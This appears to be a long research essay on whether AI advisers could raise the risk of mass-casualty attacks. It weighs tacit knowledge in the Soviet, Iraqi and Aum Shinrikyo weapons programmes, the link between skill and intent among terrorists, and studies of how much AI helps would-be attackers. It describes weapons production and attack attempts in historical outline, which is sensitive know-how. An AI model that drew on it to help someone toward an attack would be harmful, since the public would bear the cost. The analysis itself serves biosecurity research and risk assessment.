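A cult or a lone nihilist with no reason to hold back would still need the ability to carry out an attack. Al-Qaeda's microbiologist had a doctorate and money for equipment but produced nothing, so book learning is apparently only part of that ability. On this view, lack of skill does stop some attackers, and advice alone would not change that, because much of what competent people know has never been put into words.

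Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview with a researcher at George Mason University, gives a harmless example from physics. Laser laboratories once measured the quality of sapphire by hanging it from a greased thread. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such high measurements that Western colleagues suspected them of inventing the numbers. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts how he greased the thread. He ran it behind his ear or under his nose to pick up the oil on his skin, instead of using animal grease. Some people's skin was too dry and others' too oily, and the British scientists took about a year to match his results.

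Someone could have told the British the trick in one sentence and saved them many failures, but could not have passed on the year of practice that way. The visit also convinced them that the result was possible, which gave them a reason to keep trying.

Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) explain in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* that the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes two kinds of tacit knowledge. People could put the first kind into words, but they notice it only when they work directly with someone who lacks it. The second kind is too complex or too unconscious to explain, and learners pick it up only through long collaboration.

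"Skill" covers four different things in this debate:

- knowing what to do, including what to try when a step fails;
- doing it by hand;
- organising the work over months;
- getting the materials, equipment and workspace.

In the formula, the first three make up S and the fourth is M. If one in ten people with intent has each of the first three, and the three are independent, then one in 1,000 has them all. An AI that supplied only the knowledge would raise this tenfold, to one in 100, while one that supplied all three would raise it a thousandfold.

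Even tenfold may be too high, because people usually acquire manual skill and the knowledge that goes with it in the same laboratory. If everyone with the manual skill already had the knowledge, giving it to everyone else would not add any capable attackers, because they would still lack the skill.

### The Soviet and Iraqi programmes

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) concludes that developing biological weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and that results rarely match the money spent. Her book compares the large Soviet and American programmes with those of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. It draws on interviews with people who worked in the Soviet and American programmes. She conducted some of these interviews jointly with Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of biological weapons.

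Some of these veterans first told her that a terrorist could easily make such a weapon. When she asked them to go through the work stage by stage, they kept adding things the terrorist would have to know, and eventually conceded that it would not be so easy. Her questions may have steered them, but their change of mind suggests that experts forget how much they have learned.

The clearest evidence comes from the transfer of an anthrax weapon between two institutes in the Soviet bioweapons programme. The institute that developed the weapon sent the other a sample and 400 pages of documents, but the staff there tried for two years to produce it and failed. Even after the original developers joined them, the work took three more years and resulted in a different weapon from the original. The second institute's staff had state funding, specialist training and the developers' own papers. A plotter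 with a downloaded protocol would have only written instructions, probably worse than those papers.

Expertise in civilian science did not transfer quickly to weapons work either. When the Soviet Union opened a new virus institute in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists from a nearby university. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with teachers from an older facility. American scientists, who started without such teachers, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough.

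Poor organisation wasted much of what the Soviet scientists knew. Eden and colleagues describe a programme split among distant and competing institutes, with the secret police and the Communist Party present in every facility. Some staff faked results. By the 1960s the programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting 20 years earlier, and it then spent heavily for two more decades without producing weapons based on genetically engineered microbes. But according to a Soviet defector, it did produce hundreds of tons of anthrax, so a badly run programme could still be extremely dangerous.

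Iraq's programme began with competent scientists whose training did not match the work (one was a cancer specialist). The regime then replaced many of them with people it considered loyal. Fear, violence and repeated interruptions damaged the programme further. United Nations inspectors later established that Iraq had filled some bombs and warheads with biological agents, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not think it had a working weapon, by which she means one that can cause mass casualties when delivered.

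Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that gathering the right information and experts does not guarantee success, because management, organisation and working relationships determine whether people can use what they know. Secrecy makes all of these worse. Leaders who fear discovery split up the work, so that someone with a problem never meets the colleague who could solve it, and they promote people for loyalty over competence. A lone actor does not have to trust colleagues, but has to master every stage of the work.

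In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel used research on how scientists acquire and pass on knowledge to examine the 1990s fear that Soviet weapons scientists would sell their expertise abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says this expertise belonged to individuals in some institutes, but in others it belonged to whole teams, and no single member could have taken it away. She thinks Western governments were sensible to pay scientists to stay at their old institutes where the knowledge was personal, but that elsewhere the payments kept dangerous teams together.

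Vogel also studied civilian experiments that had alarmed security officials. In 2002 researchers in New York announced that they had built a poliovirus using published information and commercial supplies. Copying the work also took skill, because it depended on a step that some people in the laboratory performed much better than others, even though schools teach it. According to Hear This Idea, a visiting researcher from Belgium spent about a year there learning the step, succeeded, and then could not repeat it at home.

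Even those who invented a process can lose the ability to repeat it. In the early 2000s the United States had trouble reproducing a foam material for its Trident missile warheads, because many of the specialists had retired.

### Manuals and practice

The same gap between instructions and ability appears among terrorists using much simpler weapons. In *Beyond the Internet*, Michael Kenney (2010) uses the Greek words *techne* for abstract technical knowledge and *mētis* for the practical cunning that comes from experience. A recipe for bread is techne, and knowing from the feel of the dough that it needs more flour is mētis. Because online manuals offer mostly techne, Kenney disputes the common belief that the internet lets Islamist terrorists prepare attacks without training camps or practical experience.

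Weapons manuals for amateurs are much older than the internet (the anarchist Johann Most published one in the 1880s), and most people who relied on them have done badly. In the Islamist plots against the United States that came to light in the decade after September 11, the internet was sometimes convenient but hardly ever necessary, and many of the plotters were incompetent. Higher education did not make up for a lack of practice in Britain in June 2007, when a doctor and an engineer left two car bombs in central London and neither exploded. The next day they drove a burning car into Glasgow airport, in an attack that killed one of them and no one else.

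There are deadly exceptions. American prosecutors said that the brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 had used instructions from an online jihadist magazine. In 2011 Anders Breivik, a Norwegian far-right extremist who had taught himself largely from online sources, killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and 69 more in a shooting. He had worked alone for months without giving up, which few plotters manage. The known cases also make manuals look more useful than they are, because failed attempts to build a bomb at home usually go unreported.

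People who want practical skill still tend to seek out others who have it. Kempkey and colleagues argue that people learn things in conflict zones that AI channels do not teach, such as how to use a weapon under real conditions. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to the cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, though the attacks had multiplied before those reports appeared. Fighters with no camp or war to learn from have to rely on poorer sources. Among convicted terrorists in Britain, those on the extreme right were more likely than jihadists to have learned online.

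### What an adviser can supply

Knowledge is the part of skill that an AI adviser can most plausibly supply. The adviser can also correct the learner, which a manual can't. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports a test of specialised troubleshooting questions in which the best model answered 43.8 percent correctly, against 22.1 percent for virologists working within their own fields. The test dates from 2025, and newer models probably do better.

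Kenney's evidence therefore counts less against AI than against manuals. Much of the tacit knowledge that people could put into words stays hidden because nobody asks the right question, and an AI tutor can ask many questions. It might have suggested that the British physicists try another grease. But a model learns mainly from what people have written down, so if no Soviet scientist had written about skin oil, any suggestion to use it would have been a guess.

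The learner also has to recognise bad advice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that chatbots have invented quotations and sources that only an expert could recognise as fake, and that a beginner who trusts such answers may waste months. This problem shrinks as models improve, but it probably won't disappear in laboratory work, where an experiment can fail for reasons that neither the chatbot nor the learner can identify.

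Manual skill is harder for AI to supply. A model can suggest what went wrong from a photograph, which should shorten the practice, but the learner still has to practise. In a trial with 153 participants, access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI currently helps mostly with digital work and that physical execution remains a substantial barrier. They also cite an opposing analysis, which argues that people overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge.

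Machines and commercial services could let people avoid some of the handwork. Chan and colleagues describe a robotic system, run by AI models, that grew cells about as well as people did and detected errors in its own procedure. This is good evidence against Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's doubt that a machine could ever judge whether cells look healthy, as an experienced biologist does at a glance. Companies also make DNA to order, which once required a specialised facility.

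Her other objection to new equipment holds up better. Laboratory kits and machines create new problems as they remove old ones, and users need experience to tell a faulty machine from their own mistake. Buying a service replaces the need for skill with a need for money, a plausible identity and a supplier willing to fill the order. Even if an AI model identifies what to buy, the supplier can still refuse to sell it. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues made a similar point about earlier models in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which described information as an early stage in a long chain and listed equipment, materials and laboratory training as separate barriers.

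Organisation is the part of skill where AI's effect is least certain. A model can draw up a schedule, keep records and suggest what to do after a setback, but it can't give an impatient person the will to continue for a year. However, it could replace some of the specialists a plotter would otherwise have to recruit, which would reduce the mistrust and divided work that did so much damage in the state programmes. Chan and colleagues still expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting, and think organised groups are better able to act on advice because their members can pool skills and equipment.

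### Less than a battlefield weapon

A single attacker may also need less than the state programmes did. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed *Barriers to Bioweapons* in the roundtable, points out that armies want weapons that hit a chosen target, act predictably and spare their own troops. Someone who only wants many deaths doesn't need these features. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Hymans thinks the leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city, even though the programme was still years away from what its own staff would have called a finished weapon.

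Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leak was an accident involving material still under development, and that an agent becomes a weapon only after further work and testing. By that definition the leaked anthrax was not yet a weapon, but the definition has no bearing on how many people it could have killed. However, the anthrax came from a large plant with trained staff, so the accident is weak evidence of what a novice could make. Hymans himself dismissed the idea of a lone terrorist producing such a weapon in a basement as "a complete Hollywood fantasy", though he wrote that in 2016, before AI models could coach anyone.

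Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, doubts that the Soviet failure with genetically engineered microbes proves much, because a programme with so many problems was a poor test of the technology. The same doubt applies to Iraq, since both governments handicapped their scientists in ways that a small, competent group might avoid.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not rule out AI helping someone make a biological weapon, but she wants analysts to estimate how much it would help each kind of user. A beginner would have so much to learn that success might be impossible, while a trained biologist would have much less to learn, and a former weapons scientist even less. Chan and colleagues likewise expect people with some university training in biology to gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This again suggests that trained people are a greater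 concern than Amodei's disturbed loner, and the danger depends on how many of them would want to kill.

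## Whether able people are less willing to kill

If Amodei is right that trained people have too much to lose to want mass death, many untrained people could want it and be harmless only because they lack the skill. Another possibility is that hardly anyone wants mass death, trained or not.

Suppose that in a population of one million, 10 people have intent and 100 have the skill for some kind of attack. The ability-motive correlation can be written as a ratio, r, which is how many times likelier a person with intent is to have the skill than a person picked at random. The expected number of people with both is then

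$$10 \times r \times \frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.001\,r$$

| Skill among people with intent, compared with the whole population | Expected number with both | Number with both if AI gives everyone the skill | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as common (r = 10) | 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 times |
| Equally common (r = 1) | 0.001 | 10 | 10,000 times |
| A tenth as common (r = 0.1) | 0.0001 | 10 | 100,000 times |

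All three cases end at 10, so the correlation sets the size of the jump but not where it ends.

It also changes how we should interpret the past. In a world of eight billion, the three starting figures become 80 people, 8 people and fewer than one. If r were ten, dozens of people would already have both wanted mass death and known how to cause it, so something other than a lack of skill must have stopped them. If r were one tenth, a lack of skill would be enough to explain why we have not seen such people.

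The end point is the same only if AI teaches everyone. If it helps some people much more than others, the correlation between ability and intent still matters a great deal. Suppose it helped only the 10,000 people in the million who have a science or engineering degree, roughly the group Amodei thinks models without safeguards may soon be able to guide. If people with intent were ten times as likely as average to hold such a degree, the expected number of people with both intent and skill would be 1. If they were a tenth as likely, it would be 0.01.

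### Ordinary violence

The best evidence for Amodei's view comes from ordinary crime. In *The Effect of Education on Crime*, Lochner and Moretti (2004) found that extra schooling significantly reduces arrests and imprisonment. They used changes in American state laws that made some boys stay in school longer, because boys who leave early may differ from others in ways that also lead to crime. In the working-paper version, Lochner and Moretti (2002) estimate that one more year of school lowers a man's chance of being in prison by about 0.1 percentage points if he is white and 0.4 if he is black. A one-year rise in average schooling was associated with almost 30 percent fewer arrests for murder and assault.

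Part of their explanation is close to Amodei's. Schooling raises wages, so an educated man gives up more by going to prison, and it may make him more patient, so he gives more weight to later punishment. But in their model, schooling reduces crime only if it raises the return to honest work by more than it raises the return to crime. That is a safe assumption for assault, but much less safe for an attack that only a trained person can carry out. A plot lasting months also requires patience. The laws had no effect on college graduation, so the results concern boys who would otherwise have dropped out of high school, and we can't use them to infer the effect of a doctorate in microbiology.

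Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, linked the intelligence test scores of 700,514 Swedish men, taken at conscription, to their criminal records up to 2009. Convictions for violence became rarer at every step up the nine-point scale, which had an average of 5. Men with no such conviction scored 5.2 on average, while men convicted of homicide scored 3.6.

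Family background accounts for part of this. When Frisell and colleagues compared full brothers, the link between low scores and violent convictions shrank by nearly half, and test error could explain only some of the shrinkage. The cause matters less here than the pattern. If killers' scores are spread as widely as everyone else's but centred on 3.6, men who score in roughly the top 2 percent of the population are about one seventh as common among killers as among men in general. That would put r at about 0.15, near the bottom row of the table.

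Most homicides, though, grow out of fights, robberies and quarrels rather than plans for a massacre, and a person who loses his temper needs no skill to kill. These studies show that clever and educated men are less often violent in that way, but they include too few mass killers to support any conclusion about that group.

### Terrorists with degrees

Members of terrorist organisations are often better educated than the people around them. Of 78 Hezbollah fighters who died between 1982 and 1994 and whose schooling is on record, 47 percent had attended at least secondary school, compared with 38 percent of Lebanese people of similar age. This gap is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for region. The difference was much larger among Palestinian suicide bombers, who were far more likely than other Palestinians of their age to have finished high school and gone on to college.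 The roughly 27 members of the Jewish Underground, which attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s, included teachers, engineers, a combat pilot and a chemist.

Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, collected the names of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. They found educational records for 284, of whom 69 percent had attended university. Even if nobody without a record had attended, the share would be 48.5 percent. By comparison, about 12 percent of young people in the Arab world enrolled in university in the 1980s.

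Of the 178 people on the list whose field of study is known, 78 had studied engineering. That is 44 percent, compared with 18 percent of male students in their home countries. Engineers made up 19 percent of the full list but only about 3.5 percent of working men in those countries, or 2.1 percent without Singapore, which has unusually many engineers. For an engineering degree, r was therefore somewhere between five and nine, which is close to the top row of the table and the opposite of what Amodei expects.

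Gambetta and Hertog reject the obvious explanation, that the groups wanted bomb-makers. They found no sign that groups chose recruits for technical skill. A few specialists usually make the bombs, and many of the engineers in Hamas held management posts. The IRA and the Tamil Tigers did great damage even though most of their members had little education. There is also no general link between engineering and terrorism, since left-wing groups in Europe, Japan and Latin America attracted almost no engineers. Gambetta and Hertog develop this contrast in their later book *Engineers of jihad*.

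They think engineering appeals to people who like order and clear answers, and that engineers in many Islamic countries then didn't get the careers they had been led to expect. The second point is a problem for Amodei, because a promising career can't restrain skilled people who don't have one. Around the start of the first Palestinian uprising in 1987, the real wages of college graduates in the West Bank and Gaza fell by about 30 percent while those of high-school graduates held steady.

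The pattern was different in the West, where Gambetta and Hertog also listed 265 Islamist extremists who had carried out or plotted attacks, mostly after September 11. They could confirm that only 33 had attended university. About a fifth had criminal records, and of the 38 whose jobs were known but whose schooling was not, none worked in a profession. Engineers were still heavily over-represented among the few graduates. But as a group these men had less education than their neighbours, which fits Amodei's claim.

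Membership of a violent group is a poor measure of intent. Many Hezbollah fighters died attacking military posts, and some of the engineers on the list may never have wanted to kill a crowd. Recruiters also skew the figures because they choose among volunteers. Under al-Qaeda's constitution, members would ideally have a college degree, so the people it accepted may have been more educated than those who volunteered.

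Training in medicine, pharmacology or a natural science is more relevant than engineering to the attacks that worry Amodei most. Of the 178, 23 (13 percent) had studied one of these subjects, compared with about a tenth of male students in Egypt and Jordan. People with relevant training were therefore roughly as likely as other graduates to be drawn to these groups.

### Lone attackers and mental disorder

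Amodei's disturbed loner is unstable as well as unskilled, and lone attackers are more likely than members of groups to have a mental illness. Emily Corner and Paul Gill, then both at University College London, compared the two in *A False Dichotomy?*, using news stories, academic articles and public records. HuffPost describes their sample as 119 lone attackers and 119 group members in the United States and Europe since 1990. The odds that a lone attacker had a mental illness were 13.49 times the odds for a group member.

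Comparing odds makes the contrast sound larger than it is. If 3 percent of group members were mentally ill, odds 13.49 times as high would mean that about 29 percent of lone attackers were, roughly ten times the rate. That would be close to the rate in the general population, which common estimates put at about a quarter. The low rate for groups is the unusual one. Groups may turn away people who seem unreliable, but reporters also look harder for a diagnosis when a killer acted alone.

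*An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales*, a newer study by Jonathan Kenyon and colleagues, uses specialist risk assessments of convicted offenders instead of press reports. It also found more mental health problems among people who attacked alone or in pairs than among those who attacked in groups. Police Professional's *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* reports these problems in 57 percent of lone attackers, 45 percent of those in pairs and 10 percent of group members. The definition is broad and includes autism and other forms of neurodivergence, so these figures can't be compared with Corner and Gill's. Lone attackers completed their plans in 30 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for group members.

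However, Corner and Gill found that lone attackers with a mental disorder were at least as likely as those without one to train, stockpile weapons and carry out a successful attack. This weakens the assumption that people with a mental disorder cannot follow a plan. But most of those attacks were simple, so the finding doesn't show that such people could manage months of laboratory work.

### Kaczynski and Ivins

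Theodore Kaczynski had both a disturbed mind and great discipline. He entered Harvard at 16, earned a doctorate in mathematics and taught at Berkeley. A court-appointed psychiatrist later diagnosed him with schizophrenia, which Kaczynski disputed. He resigned from Berkeley in 1969 and then moved to a cabin in Montana, so he no longer had a career to lose when he sent his first bomb in 1978.

His talent and doctorate in mathematics did not make him a good bomb-maker either. In 1979 he got a bomb onto an airliner, but it only filled the cabin with smoke, and the pilots landed safely. He first killed someone in 1985, after seven years of practice. His intelligence probably helped him learn and stay hidden, and his patience kept him going.

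Bruce Ivins, the man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001, had the training the attack required. He had worked for many years on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He died by suicide in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the case. The Justice Department closed the investigation in 2010 and named him as the sole culprit. It relied on a genetic link between the spores in the letters and a flask in his care, unexplained late hours in the laboratory, and his mental state.

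There are serious doubts about Ivins's guilt. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the laboratory evidence in 2011 and judged it consistent with a link to the flask, but not enough on its own to prove where the spores came from. Other people had access to the flask, and some former colleagues doubted that Ivins could have prepared the powder at work without anyone noticing. The FBI had also spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared.

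These doubts about Ivins's guilt matter less here than they would in court, because someone with rare skill was willing to kill even if it wasn't Ivins. The spores belonged to a strain that laboratories used for research, so whoever prepared them had probably worked with such material.

It is less clear that the sender wanted to kill many people. Some of the letters told the recipient to take penicillin, which is odd advice from someone trying to kill as many people as possible. Investigators suspected that Ivins wanted to revive support for a troubled vaccine programme. If so, his career gave him a motive for the attack, whereas Amodei would expect it to have deterred him.

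### Doctors and engineers with bombs

A jury convicted only one doctor, Bilal Abdulla, of conspiracy to murder over the British car bombs of 2007, which became known as a doctors' plot. Abdulla worked at a hospital near Glasgow. His accomplice Kafeel Ahmed, an engineer studying for a doctorate, died of burns from the attack on Glasgow airport. The jury acquitted a second doctor, a neurologist. Ahmed's brother, also a doctor, admitted only to withholding information.

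Both plotters clearly intended to kill, since they left one of the cars outside a busy London nightclub, but their bombs failed. Medical training doesn't cover explosives, and Ahmed's engineering was apparently too unrelated to bomb-making to help. A researcher who counted both men as skilled because of their degrees would wrongly treat the case as one of skill combined with intent, when they lacked the skill to build a working bomb.

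A more recent case in India may turn out to be similar. A car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed 11 people on 10 November 2025. Telegraph India's *NIA charges doctors in Red Fort blast case linked to AQIS terror* (2026) reports that the National Investigation Agency, India's counter-terrorism police, accused ten people in May 2026 of belonging to an offshoot of al-Qaeda's South Asian branch. Five of them are doctors, including the alleged bomber, who died in the explosion. According to Hindustan Times' *Lucknow doctor, Saharanpur physician among 10 named in NIA chargesheet*, one of the doctors had come top in a medical entrance exam and taught at a medical college, and another was a specialist in internal medicine.

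The explosion and the deaths are not in dispute, and investigators say DNA identified the driver as one of the doctors, but the conspiracy and the roles of the other accused are still allegations. Reports differ on how many people the agency has accused, and Republic World's *Delhi Red Fort Blast Case* (2026) gives more than one figure. On 5 November 2026, according to Webindia123's *Delhi Red Fort blast case* (2026), the court was only about to hear arguments on framing charges, the step at which an Indian judge decides what the accused must stand trial for.

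If the allegations hold up, they will show that several successful professionals can share a wish to kill, which Amodei would find surprising. They would not show that medical training gives someone the skill to build a bomb, since the agency describes the explosives as the product of trial and error, according to Singh's report for The Pioneer, *Red Fort blast* (2026). One of the doctors had also lost a government post in 2021 after repeated absences, so not all of the careers were promising.

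### Which able people are less willing

Amodei's negative correlation between ability and willingness to kill fits ordinary killers and the Western jihadists of the years after September 11 well, but not the Jewish Underground or the Islamist groups of the Muslim world, whose members were several times as likely to be engineers as the working population. Motive probably explains the difference. People who kill in anger or during a robbery tend to have little schooling, while political and religious movements recruit from universities, particularly where graduates feel cheated of the lives they expected.

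Nobody has a usable estimate of how willing trained biologists are to kill, though they matter most to Amodei's argument. There are too few of them for their peaceful record to support him much. Esvelt puts the number of people who can assemble an influenza virus at 30,000. If they were as inclined to violence as other people, and plotted attacks at the rate of jihadists in the United States (one plot a year for every 80 million people), they would produce one plot in about 2,700 years. At ten times that rate, it would still take 270 years. We would therefore expect decades without an attack from them even if training had no effect on willingness.

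By the same arithmetic, one attacker from such a small profession is more than we should expect, so the anthrax letters count slightly against a negative correlation between ability and willingness to kill. One case is weak evidence, especially since the sender may not have wanted mass death. It does suggest that people who handle dangerous material every day can act on a grievance that would not lead someone else to attack.

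All these estimates of r concern single people, whereas a group such as Aum Shinrikyo can pool skill and intent.

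## Aum Shinrikyo: money, scientists and intent in one group

Aum Shinrikyo had a leader who wanted mass death, followers trained in chemistry, medicine and virology, and, according to a member of its inner circle, as much money as it needed. In five years of attempts, its germs and toxins made nobody ill, as far as anyone knows, and its nerve gas killed about 20 people. Hardly any other private group has combined intent, training and money on this scale, so the case is the best available test of why such attacks are rare.

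After September 11, people argued in the abstract about whether terrorists could build such weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, told VICE it had occurred to him that Aum Shinrikyo had already tried. Starting in 2008, he and his team interviewed members of the group in Tokyo, some of them on death row. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) published the results in *Aum Shinrikyo*. In the second edition (2012), they corrected one finding and concluded that the group had made all of its sarin in laboratories and none in the factory it built for the purpose.

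The interviews leave gaps. Prison rules limited each one to an hour and banned recording. Hideo Murai, who ran the scientific work, had been stabbed to death in April 1995, and Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, refused to talk. So most of what we know about why the biological programme failed comes from Endo's colleagues, especially Tomomasa Nakagawa, the leader's doctor, and they may have had reasons to blame Endo. Japan hanged the leader and 12 followers in 2018, including Endo and Nakagawa, so none of them can be interviewed now.

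### A yoga school turns violent

Shoko Asahara, a nearly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. He had about 35 followers in 1986 and about 4,000 by the end of 1989. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, a terrorism researcher who had worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, puts the membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995, with tens of thousands more in Russia. Bleek also cites a US Senate estimate that the group had more than $1 billion in 1995. Other estimates go as low as $300 million. Followers who became monks or nuns gave up everything they owned, and new members could pay thousands of dollars to drink a vial of Asahara's blood.

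Several of the men closest to Asahara had good degrees and promising careers. Murai was a physicist who had left a job at a steel company. Endo had trained in veterinary medicine and was studying viruses as a graduate student at Kyoto University. Nakagawa was barely a year out of medical school when he became a monk, and Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. According to a 1995 US Senate staff statement, Tsuchiya joined because the group had better laboratories than his university. He told Danzig's team that he had an out-of-body experience during his first yoga session. The Senate staff also noted that a number of other members were poorly educated and from working-class families.

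There is no sign that the scientists joined Aum in order to kill. A survey of young Japanese scientists in 1987 would probably have found no wish for mass death. Asahara had that wish first, and the scientists came to share it, or at least to obey it, after they joined. Estimates of the correlation between ability and motive would miss such cases if they rely on what trained people want before they join a group.

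The violence grew gradually. In September 1988 a follower drowned by accident during religious training, and the leaders secretly burned his body because they were seeking legal recognition as a religion. Early the next year they strangled one of his friends, who knew about the cover-up and wanted to leave. Asahara then preached that an enlightened person may kill someone to save them from bad karma. In November 1989 six members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. A follower later testified that Asahara always assigned several people to a crime so that each would watch the others.

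In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara received 1,783 votes out of roughly 500,000. He concluded that ordinary people were not worth saving. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* describes the group's first biological attack, that spring, as a punishment for the voters. The defeat cannot be the whole explanation, because Fumihiro Joyu, the group's spokesman, recalled that Asahara had already decided in 1989 to hasten the end of the world and saw the election as a last chance to take power peacefully.

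Asahara's intent lasted, but work on weapons stopped, resumed and changed direction. Nakagawa said that it all depended on Asahara's mood. The inner circle loved science fiction and discussed plasma guns and giant mirrors in space. Danzig and colleagues found no strategy behind the choice of weapons, only an attraction to the weapons themselves. Most violent groups stay with guns and bombs because these are cheap and dependable, but Asahara seems to have given those advantages little weight.

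### Harmless germs

Endo's team first tried to make botulinum toxin, a nerve poison that bacteria produce. In the spring and summer of 1990, members sprayed their product from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nakagawa put the number of releases at between 20 and 40. Nobody fell ill, and one member who nearly drowned in a tank of the liquid was unharmed. Danzig and colleagues calculated from members' memories that the group made about 450 tonnes of the liquid, a figure Bleek thinks may be too high.

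The programme stopped that October and resumed in 1992 with anthrax. Endo had obtained a vaccine strain, which does not cause the disease. Others in the inner circle knew this but believed he had made it deadly, though analysis of surviving samples indicates that he had not. In the summer of 1993 the group sprayed tonnes of this material in Tokyo, first from one of its own buildings and then from trucks. Members who accidentally breathed it in stayed healthy, which made some of them suspect it was useless. Endo blamed the sprayers. By August Asahara was losing interest in biological weapons, and he later decided that American warnings about them were a trick to make groups like his waste time.

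Danzig and colleagues attribute the failure to how the group worked as well as to the difficulty of the science. Endo knew viruses, but his programme used bacteria, with which he apparently had little practical experience. The group could not advertise for a bacteriologist, so it gave the job to the most suitable person it trusted. It also built equipment it could have bought, because it feared discovery, and the equipment kept breaking down. Its leaders ordered bulk production before anyone had established that the product was dangerous.

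Aum's hierarchy made these problems worse. Endo owed his high position mainly to his religious standing and his success in raising money, so his programme survived repeated failures. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), leaders often exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara. Hardly anyone could check what they told him because of the secrecy.

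Danzig also thinks that biology is harder to learn from books than chemistry because it depends more on tacit knowledge. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said when he presented the report, whereas a trained chemist can "follow the recipe." Chemists can also test a product within hours, while Endo's colleagues never learned for certain what was wrong with theirs.

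### Nerve gas in Matsumoto and Tokyo

Tsuchiya fits Danzig's description of a chemist with a recipe. He was well trained but had never made a weapon. He produced a small amount of sarin in the summer of 1993 after about a month's work, relying mostly on scientific literature. He said he thought at first that the group wanted a sample to help it defend itself against a gas attack. That may be true, since Asahara often told his followers that enemies were attacking them, but Tsuchiya was on trial for murder and had reason to say it.

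With recipes, the group could make sarin only in the laboratory. Murai wanted 70 tonnes of it, and about 100 members built and ran a factory that the United Nations later estimated had cost $30 million. The factory leaked, suffered serious accidents and never produced any sarin. Nakagawa blamed its managers, who he thought had no idea how to run such a large project and simply tried to enlarge what Tsuchiya had done in the laboratory. In 1994 the group tried and failed to recruit Russian engineers with experience of making sarin.

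The first attacks with sarin failed too. In December 1993 members tried to kill the head of a rival religious movement with sarin from a truck, but the truck caught fire and one of the attackers nearly died. Murai had overruled an engineer in the group who warned him that this would happen, but after the attack the group built a better truck.

On 27 June 1994 members drove the new truck to Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, to kill judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group. The wind carried the gas into nearby flats and houses. The judges survived, but seven people died within days, and an eighth died in 2008 after 14 years in a coma. Counts of the injured range from 200 to 600.

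Aum improvised its attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The group had destroyed its stock of sarin that winter because it feared a police search. In March it learned that a raid was coming and had Tsuchiya make a new batch within about two days. This batch was about half as pure as the gas used in Matsumoto. During the morning rush hour, five men carried it onto trains in plastic bags and punctured the bags.

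Sources disagree about how many people the attacks harmed. Prosecutors first counted 11 dead and 3,796 injured, and later figures rose to 13 dead and 6,252 injured. CFR's *Aum Shinrikyo* gives 12 dead and about 6,000 people who sought medical attention. A glossary published with Bleek's paper also gives 12 dead, but only 1,039 injured. The death toll changed partly because some victims died much later, including a fourteenth in 2020. Injury counts depend on the definition, and Danzig and colleagues say the highest figure mostly counts people who claimed compensation. They think only a few hundred people suffered serious physical injury, which still makes Tokyo a mass-casualty attack. Matsumoto is a borderline case.

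Nakagawa compiled a list of 12 chemical attacks, if the last cyanide attempts, in the spring of 1995, count as one. Only three killed anyone. One of those three was the murder of a man the group suspected of informing the police.

### Years of missed warnings

Aum found nearly all its helpers among its own followers, so it rarely had to expose itself by asking outsiders for help. The group was still conspicuous. Parents complained to the authorities that it had taken their children, and a national magazine ran a seven-part exposé in October 1989. After the Sakamoto family disappeared the following month, relatives found one of the group's badges in the family's home. One of the family's murderers ran away in 1990 with $1.5 million of Aum's money and bargained with Asahara over payment for his silence.

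The weapons work also attracted attention. In 1993 neighbours in Tokyo complained so much about the stench from the anthrax building that the police came and took samples, but according to Bleek nobody tested them until after the subway attack. After the Matsumoto attack the police suspected a resident, Yoshiyuki Kono, because he kept weedkiller at home. His wife was among the victims, and her death in 2008 raised the toll to eight. In November 1994 officers took soil from outside the sarin factory and found residue from sarin production. Newspapers reported the discovery on 1 January 1995.

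Outsiders were also growing suspicious. According to a second Senate staff statement hosted by FAS, the American analyst Kyle Olson argued in January 1995 that terrorists had carried out the Matsumoto attack as a rehearsal and would strike the Tokyo subway next. He did not name Aum, but other commentators hinted at its involvement.

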